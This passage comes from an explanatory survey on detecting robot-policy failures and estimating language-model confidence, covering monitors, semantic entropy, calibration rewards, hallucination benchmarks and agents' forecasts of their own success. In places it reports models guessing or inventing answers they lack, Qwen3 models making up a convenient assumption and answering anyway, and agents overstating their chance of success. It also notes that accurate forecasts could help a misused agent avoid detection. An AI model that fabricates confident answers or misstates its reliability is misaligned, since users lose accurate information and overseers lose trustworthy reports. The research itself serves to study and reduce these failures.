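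VLA-FAIL also measures the Mahalanobis distance between the features in the policy's last layer and those from its training data. Many VLA policies compute an action chunk by starting from random noise and refining it, so the features can vary even when the image stays the same. VLA-FAIL uses the same noise every time to remove this variation. It calculates a distance for each position in the chunk and uses the largest. The monitor raises an alarm if either the plan score or the feature distance is too high. It needs the data used to adapt the policy to its tasks and some attempts to set the thresholds, but no examples of failure.

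Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks with two VLA policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, using about 80 attempts per policy and task. They report the area under the *precision-recall curve*, which is 1 for a perfect monitor. The curve plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of failures caught.

| Task and policy | Plan score | Feature distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
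| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The plan score did well when failing robots made jerky movements. The feature distance was better when they repeated an action endlessly or made a habitual movement that did not fit the scene. With a combination of the two, an engineer doesn't have to know beforehand which one suits the task, but the combination can perform much worse than the better of the two.

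VLA-FAIL added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to the time needed to compute each action chunk. Its plan score did better than Sentinel's plan check on nearly all the real tasks, possibly because it uses only the plan the robot was following, whereas Sentinel's check also counts disagreement with plans the robot never used. However, VLA-FAIL can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since the robot's features and plans may both look normal.

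### Reading progress from the policy's activations

A robot that has calmly stopped is also falling behind schedule. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, detect this from the activations inside π0.5. They take successful demonstrations and label each moment with the fraction of time remaining, so the label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts this label. If successful attempts last $\mu$ seconds on average and the probe's prediction at time $t$ is $\hat\zeta_t$, the failure score is

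$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Suppose a task normally takes 20 seconds. After 12 seconds, 40% of it should remain. If the probe predicts that 70% still remains, the score is 0.3. The score stays low early in an attempt because little progress is expected by then. After 5 seconds, even a robot that has done nothing scores only about 0.25.

In simulation, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of successful attempts, the probe had caught no failures after a quarter of the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Its AUROC for separating failed attempts from successful ones was 0.91, and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. SAFE-MLP, an earlier monitor trained on both successes and failures, scored 0.93, and 0.90 on the left-out tasks. Each check by the probe takes 0.026 milliseconds.

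An alarm that goes off when an attempt runs unusually long would be a useful comparison, because the score rises with time unless the predicted progress keeps up, and such an alarm would also catch a stuck robot. The probe has to outperform this alarm to justify access to the policy's activations.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of six tasks. Its AUROC for detecting failures that had already happened was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26, worse than chance, for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that beans can spill even when the robot acts normally, and that the spill may be too small in the image to change the activations much. But when they left the coffee-bean task out of the training data, the AUROC for it was 0.84. With so few attempts, the results for single tasks are not very reliable.

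### Learning from failed attempts

A monitor can learn to recognise failure from failed attempts, including those in which the robot appears calm, but collecting them can damage the robot or its surroundings. They are also hard to label. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot correctly but then fail to put it in a bowl. Labelling the whole attempt a failure teaches the monitor to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure.

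Park, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* without asking anyone to mark when the failure began. They train a monitor to score the most suspicious moment of a failed attempt higher than that of a successful one. They also find where the score rises most sharply in each failed attempt, and train the monitor to score moments after that point higher than moments before it.

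In simulation with the VLA policy OpenVLA, the new monitor had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 83% on tasks left out of its training. The Mahalanobis distance scored 67% on familiar tasks but 51% on the new ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a real robot arm, the new monitor scored 91% and 97% on two sets of new tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP.

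Park and colleagues also report that their monitor beat a vision-language model by 13 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that model, because a single "failure" verdict at any moment counted as an alarm. As with the 100 checks above, this rule can produce many false alarms even if each verdict is usually right.

Most monitors assess what has already happened. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also try to predict what the next action will lead to:

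1. They train a network to estimate the risk of failure from camera images. The target is 0 throughout a successful attempt and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
2. They freeze this network and train another to predict how its internal description of the scene will change if the robot carries out a proposed action chunk.
3. They use the frozen network to estimate the risk of the predicted scene.
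4. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present risk or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

Training the predictor requires both successful and failed attempts, but the thresholds come only from the successful ones. The prediction depends on the proposed action. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when the researchers replaced each action chunk with one from another attempt at the same task.

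The next table compares monitors of π0, another VLA policy, on simulated tasks. Detection time is a fraction of the attempt's length, and missed failures count as 1. The percentages are calculated from the averages Liu and colleagues report.

| Monitor | Trained on failures | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | No | 99% | 93% | 0.16 |
| Sentinel's plan check | No | 94% | 79% | 0.24 |
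| RND | No | 84% | 9% | 0.41 |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 84% | 11% | 0.38 |
| ReAP | Yes | 78% | 5% | 0.40 |

Diff-DAgger, which measures uncertainty in how the policy generates actions, seems to give the earliest warnings, but only because it flags almost everything. The thresholds had nominal error levels of 5% to 25%, so an engineer should count false alarms on new successful attempts instead of relying on those levels. RND, which detects unfamiliar observations, did about as well as SAFE-MLP without using any examples of failure. ReAP raised fewer false alarms than either but missed more failures.

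Predicting future risk helps ReAP modestly. With OpenVLA, adding the predicted risk raised the share of failures caught from about 70% to 81%, but also raised the share of successes wrongly flagged from about 21% to 27%. On three real tasks with π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The robots carried on after each alarm, so these tests don't show whether the warnings came early enough to prevent the failures.

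### Comparing simulated outcomes with a standard

An older approach is for robots that plan with an explicit model of their surroundings. The model contains the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and rewards that represent what the user wants. A planning algorithm uses the model to choose actions, and the same model can predict how well the task will go.

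Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, illustrate this with a truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Before the truck leaves, a dispatcher has to decide whether to let it go, and might require a 90% chance of arriving within 30 minutes without meeting the gang. The software simulates the delivery 1,000 times, with the gang moving at random according to the model. If only 700 simulated deliveries meet the requirement, the truck should not leave.

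This method needs no failed attempts, and it can give a warning before the robot has moved. It also fits the definition of a limit of competence, because the required standard is explicit. If the dispatcher accepts a delivery time of 45 minutes, the software can reassess the same simulations without retraining.

The predicted outcome is one of five factors in the full framework, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*. The other four are whether the planning algorithm can find a good plan, whether the model and data are valid, whether the system's goals match the user's, and how the system has performed in the past. Israelsen and colleagues give working calculations for the predicted outcome and the quality of the planning algorithm. For the remaining three, they describe the difficulties and some promising ideas.

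### Reassessing when observations stop matching the model

A robot's forecast of its own performance, made before departure, can go out of date, for example if debris blocks a road. Simulating the task again at every step would catch this but could take too much computing power. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the robot reassesses its competence only when an observation is surprising.

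The initial simulation gives a probability for everything the robot might observe at each step. The *surprise index* of an actual observation is the total probability of all less likely observations. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% for one, 7% for two and 3% for three. Seeing one crater has an index of 7% + 3% = 10%. Seeing two has an index of 3%, which is below the researchers' threshold of 5%, so the software simulates the rest of the task again from the robot's current position.

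The test used a simulated world where a robot chose among three delivery points and tried to avoid craters and dust, with 100 deliveries in each condition. When the obstacles stayed in place, reassessment made no difference. When the obstacles moved after ten steps and the robot's software did not receive a new map, the robot made significantly more deliveries with reassessment than with only the initial forecast. Its confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared and fell when new ones appeared.

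This test was easy in one important way, because the software's model had exactly the same rules of movement as the simulated world and only its map was out of date. The robot's observations could correct the map, so each new forecast used a better model than the last.

A model with the wrong rules is much more dangerous. Suppose the truck's model assumes dry roads, where the truck can stop within 10 metres, but ice has increased the distance to 30 metres. The simulations contain no skids, so the initial confidence is high. The first real skid has a low surprise index and triggers a reassessment. But the software still assumes dry roads when it simulates the rest of the journey, so its confidence is as high as before.

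The robot may also encounter no surprise until it is too late. Reassessments will be rare if its model is so vague that it gives some probability to almost everything, or if the model is precise but wrong about something nobody monitors. Conlon and colleagues checked only the craters and dust zones within view, so a robot that damaged its wheels could keep its high confidence as long as the view matched the map. An engineer could reduce the danger by treating repeated surprises as evidence against the model and making the robot stop instead of rerunning the same simulation.

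Learned monitors do not need such a model, but they depend on their training data in a similar way. However, they can catch some failures that nobody thought to include in a model.

### Planning around predicted failures

After a warning, a robot can sometimes choose a route where failure is less likely instead of stopping or asking for help. Suppose one corridor takes 60 seconds but has a 10% chance of trapping the robot, and freeing it takes 300 seconds. The expected time is 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 seconds. A second corridor that takes 80 seconds and has a 1% chance of trapping the robot is the better choice, because its expected time is 83 seconds.

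*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) estimates these probabilities from the robot's camera images. One network finds the parts of an image where the robot's distance estimates are probably wrong. Another predicts whether those errors will make the robot crash or get stuck. Blank walls may cause many errors, for example, but the errors matter only if the robot needs to avoid those walls. The software then updates the probability of failure for that part of the map and plans a new route if necessary.

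As with Daftry's drone, the network that finds distance errors needs no human labels, but the network that predicts crashes needs examples of failure, which came from logs of a human operator stepping in. It needs fewer examples than a network trained on whole images, because it only processes the parts where distance errors are likely.

The researchers compared this planner with one that counts past failures on each part of the map, so it has to fail in a place before it learns to avoid it. A wheeled robot using the new planner completed all 11 tasks in an indoor maze and all 20 on a whole floor of a building. With the counting planner, it completed 73% of the maze tasks and 80% of the others. In simulation, the failure predictor recognised more than 70% of both recoverable and unrecoverable failures. Most of its errors involved causes of failure that looked very different from those in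 its training data.

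## Getting a confidence estimate from a language model for one answer

Four main signals can indicate how confident a language model is in an answer: the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, a percentage it states, the agreement among repeated answers, and its internal activations. These signals can give different estimates for the same answer, and training can improve or ruin them.

### Four ways to compute confidence

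Before writing each *token* (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the *token probability* of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence in its answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the highest probability among the answer letters as the confidence, so a model that gives B a probability of 0.85 is 85% confident in B.

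This is harder for free text, because the probability of an answer is split between its different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". An engineer can instead average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. That average is misleading for *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has usually settled the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities even if the reasoning was wrong.

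A *stated confidence* is a percentage that the prompt asks the model to add to its answer. This works through any text interface, including for the many models whose token probabilities users can't see. However, some models state nearly the same number every time, so the number can hardly be used to rank their answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Google's Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test.

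*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and using the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence estimate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Sampling exposes this kind of guess, but not an error that the model repeats. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", ten attempts all gave 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. Ten samples also take about ten times the computation of one.

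A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer will be right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, record the activations $h$ at the last token of the question, note whether the model then answers correctly, and fit

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to many such examples. The probe takes almost no time to run and gives its estimate before the model has written a word. But it requires access to the activations and a supply of questions with known answers.

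### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers doesn't work when the model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning. Usually another language model decides whether two answers imply each other. If a share $p_m$ of the samples has meaning $m$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

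Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The unit is the *nat*, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if they had ten different meanings. It would also be 2.30 here if the software treated each wording as a separate answer and no two wordings matched, making the model appear to guess at random.

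The entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If seven of ten samples are Canberra and the other three are each a different city, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the most common answer's share is 70%. Neither the entropy nor that share is the probability that the answer is right, so an engineer has to use held-out questions to set a threshold.

Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. If the model would answer "Canberra" 70% of the time in the long run, about 30% of ten-sample batches would contain either five or fewer "Canberra" answers or nine or more.

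### What a stated percentage measures

When a language model states its confidence as a percentage, it might make up the number when asked, or it might report an estimate it had already computed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that Gemma 3 27B reports an existing estimate. They took the activations at the line break just after the answer to a question with low stated confidence, and copied them to the same position for a question with high stated confidence. The model then stated lower confidence for the second question, although the question and its answer were unchanged. The model has not yet processed the request for a confidence rating at that line break, so it seems to form an estimate automatically and retrieve it later.

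The stored estimate also contained information that the token probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates the quality of its answer, not only how easily it produced the words.

Kumaran's later paper casts doubt on whether this extra information is about correctness. Four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, but only 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether the model would show its answer.

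Stated confidence could predict whether a model answers or abstains simply because the model withdraws any answer whose confidence is below some cutoff. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model answered or abstained, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also tracked the decision to answer more closely than it tracked correctness.

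If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is low, that confidence predicts its behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the withheld answers were wrong. Token probabilities seem to be a better signal of whether an answer is correct when they are available and the model has not reasoned first.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models at Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one option, because the models chose it too rarely. Comparing a few given answers is apparently easier than judging that all of them are wrong.

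For free-text questions, the model wrote an answer and was then shown that answer and asked whether it was true or false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gave to the token for "true". On short answers, *P(True)* separated right answers from wrong ones better when the model also saw five of its own sampled answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, most values were close to 50%.

They also trained models to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone:

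1. Sample 30 answers to each question and check them.
2. If 20 are right, add 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data.
3. Add an extra output to the model, and train it and the rest of the model to predict these labels.

After training on trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school mathematics word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on four kinds of task raised the AUROC to 0.75 on the mathematics problems and 0.85 on guessing the last word, even though mathematics word problems were not among the four.

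P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. The model's P(IK) was 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, even though the model had not been trained on questions with source material.

### An inner signal or apparent difficulty

A model could predict its own success without any knowledge of itself, because some questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training two models on different data and comparing them on trivia questions that only one got right. Model A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. For model B, the averages were 41% and 48%. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model,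 but not much.

Later work has mostly found the same. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) attributes part of the reported success of probes to patterns in the questions.

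Ashuach and colleagues think such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. The three small models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that could predict one model's errors could also predict many of another's. On questions that only one of two models got right, a probe on the model's own activations did about 5% better than a probe on another model's for factual questions, but no better for mathematics. Perhaps a model's own activations show whether it has retrieved a fact from memory, while any model's activations can show how difficult a calculation is.

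In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a model's choices, rather than its stated confidence, to test whether it can detect its own uncertainty. In the *Delegate Game*, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, and the two try to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt includes earlier questions that show how good the teammate is. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

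Most recent models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the correlation between a model's decision to answer and its correctness on an earlier test, after accounting for visible features such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Correctness is a demanding standard, since a model may be confident and wrong. When Ackerman used the spread of the token probabilities instead of correctness, the best correlation was nearly 0.5.

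How difficult a question looked often mattered at least as much. Several models delegated more of the factual questions with numeric answers, even though they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone. The gain was 5 percentage points on one question set and 9 on another.

A model can also have a useful confidence signal but set a bad cutoff for acting on it. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely. Similar patterns appeared when the models could skip a question instead of delegating it, so misjudging the teammate was probably not the cause.

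Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined other experiments that were said to show that models can report on their own activations. In these tests, a model predicts labels computed from its internal states. Simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models, so success does not require introspection. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), concludes that models have some ability to monitor themselves but are largely overconfident and have trouble adjusting their confidence based on past performance.

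The activation-swapping experiment shows that Gemma's stated confidence depends on an internal state, but that state could itself encode how hard the question looks. Models probably use both kinds of information and rely heavily on apparent difficulty. If so, a stronger model may judge an answer better than the model that wrote it. Neither is likely to do well on questions that look easy but that the answering model gets wrong.

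### Why scoring only right and wrong rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers reward them for it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even when $p$ is 1%. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer containing false claims.

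They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so compared with a right answer, abstaining costs 1 point and an error costs 10.

The prompt has to include the target, because otherwise the model has no information about how cautious to be. Testing the model with several targets also shows whether its behaviour changes as it should, without asking it for a percentage.

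This explains why guessing survives training. To explain why a model lacks the answer in the first place, Kalai and colleagues point to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained only to imitate that text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Better scoring would make "I don't know" a better response than a guess, although the model would still lack the missing birthdays.

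### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Most reasoning models learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtract the Brier score from this reward:

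$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A confident error now earns −1, while an error with a stated confidence of 10% earns −0.01.

It might seem that the model could do well by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. By the algebra used earlier for the Brier score, however, the average reward is

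$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model does best to state a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that the answer is right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.20 if it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0 if the model states 0%.

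Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores at most $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, so a model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0. The Brier score works because it limits the penalty for a confident error.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack information. The table compares several confidence signals on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Every row except the last is for a model trained with the ordinary reward.

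| Confidence signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for ranking answers. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better but were far too high. Recalibration could have corrected them for similar questions.

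The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without this analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

The results were more mixed in mathematics. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier did equally well and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar question sets, the RLCR model's ECE was still high, at 0.21, and its confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%. These results also come from one small model answering single questions, whereas an agent would need a reward based on the outcome of its whole task.

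### Where current models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools and is prompted to answer only if it is confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero.

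The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got 68 right and $68 - 46 = 22$ wrong, and it declined the other 10 or answered them partly right. Its hallucination rate was 22 out of 32, or about 70%. If it declined all 10, then 22 of the 90 answers it gave were wrong, or 24%.

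Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If it got $c$ questions right out of 100, it got $0.11(100 - c)$ wrong, so

$$c - 0.11(100 - c) = 54$$

This gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one, and Carbon is better if the harm is greater.

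Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate isn't enough on its own, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

These figures don't show whether Carbon is better than Fable 5.1 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it may just require more confidence before it answers. Testing this would require comparing their error rates when both answer the same share of questions. The instructions are also vague about how confident a model should be. A penalty of one point makes it worthwhile to answer at any confidence above 50%, but a model told to answer only if confident might reasonably wait for 90%. Models released since the start of November may also have changed the ranking.

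Models have still improved quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the highest accuracies, 39%, but a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. The rise from 4.8 to 54 therefore probably understates the improvement.

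### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions have a false premise or leave out something essential, so a model should abstain however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most.

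Later results support this for small open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions, and attributes the gap to the reasoning training. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

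*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that Qwen3 models often identify the missing information in their written reasoning, then invent a convenient assumption and answer anyway. Li and Gu trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that was prompted to abstain when appropriate. Ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem improved abstention on seven benchmarks and cut the reasoning on unanswerable questions by about half. This suggests that the models could already detect unanswerable questions and mainly needed to learn to abstain from answering them.

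The damage from reasoning training is therefore at least partly reversible. AA-Omniscience also shows that some current models often decline to answer when they don't know a fact, though noticing a missing premise is a different skill.

Any such improvement could come from abstaining more on all questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer questions using retrieved documents, includes Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain. The training raised its rate of correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but it then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 50% for the original model. The original model had correctly answered 43% of the questions that the trained model declined, so the training made the model much more cautious but hardly better at choosing which questions to decline.

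## Asking an agent for its chance of success before it starts

A forecast made before an agent starts a task can decide whether the agent should attempt it at all. This matters most when a failed attempt is expensive or hard to undo, as when an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database. There is no finished answer to examine yet, so the agent can't use an answer's token probabilities or compare several answers without doing much of the work first. (A finished answer may help less than one would expect, since GPT-5.2-Codex, in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, ranked coding tasks no better after seeing the patch than before.)

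In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on LLMs' forecasts of their own success, mostly with models released in 2024 and 2025. They point out that accurate forecasts would also make a misused agent more dangerous, because an agent carrying out a cyberattack could avoid steps that would fail and get it detected.

### When a task is worth attempting

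Suppose an agent can accept or decline a contract. Success earns $G$, failure loses $L$ and declining earns nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, accepting is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, so it should accept when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

This is Chow's rule again, because declining costs $G$ and failing costs $G + L$ compared with succeeding. If success earns one dollar and failure loses one, the threshold is 50%. If failure loses four dollars instead, the threshold is 80%.

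Suppose an agent can solve half of the one-dollar contracts but states an 80% chance of success for each. At that success rate it would earn an average of 60 cents per contract, so it accepts them all. It wins a dollar on half of them and loses a dollar on the other half, so it earns nothing on average. An agent with perfect foresight would accept only the half it can solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

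Real agents fall somewhere in between. If a share $f$ of the contracts is solvable, and the agent accepts a share $a$ of the solvable ones and a share $b$ of the others, its average profit is

$$f\,a\,G - (1-f)\,b\,L$$

With one-dollar contracts and $f = 1/2$, this is $(a-b)/2$ dollars. An agent that accepts half of the contracts at random has $a = b$ and earns nothing, just like one that accepts everything. An agent makes a profit only if it declines some contracts and its forecasts rank the solvable ones higher than the rest.

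In a companion post by the same researchers, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that acting on its forecasts meant accepting every contract and earning nothing. With a better threshold for accepting contracts, the model would have earned about 10 cents per contract from the same forecasts, equivalent to accepting, for example, 60% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the others. The 10 cents is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same results they scored it on.

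Such a weak forecast is useful only when success is about as likely as failure. If the agent can solve 90% of the contracts, it earns an average of 80 cents per contract offered by accepting them all, but only 50 cents by accepting 60% of the solvable ones and 40% of the others. If it can solve only 10%, the same selection loses an average of 30 cents, so the agent should decline everything. The companion post found this pattern in real models, whose forecasts beat chance only in a fairly narrow range of difficulty, even with the best threshold.

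### Forecasts for 1,140 short coding tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task, told it not to write a solution, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. The model then attempted the task in a separate run.

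The researchers turned off reasoning because a reasoning model could solve such a short task in its hidden reasoning and then assess a finished answer instead of predicting its success. The results may therefore understate how well a model could do this if it were allowed to think about the task's difficulty.

Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested was overconfident. Most were still better than chance at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail (an AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, although most Claude models still ranked them worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trends. In the companion post, the researchers adjusted the mix of tasks so that each model could solve half. Llama-3-70B, the least capable model, would then have earned the most by acting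 on its own forecasts, because it was less overconfident than the others.

### Nine contracts in a row

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their failures. A model received nine one-dollar contracts one after another, each for a BigCodeBench task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was then told whether the code had passed and how much money it had made so far. All of this stayed in its context for the next contract. The prompt also included an instruction to treat failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

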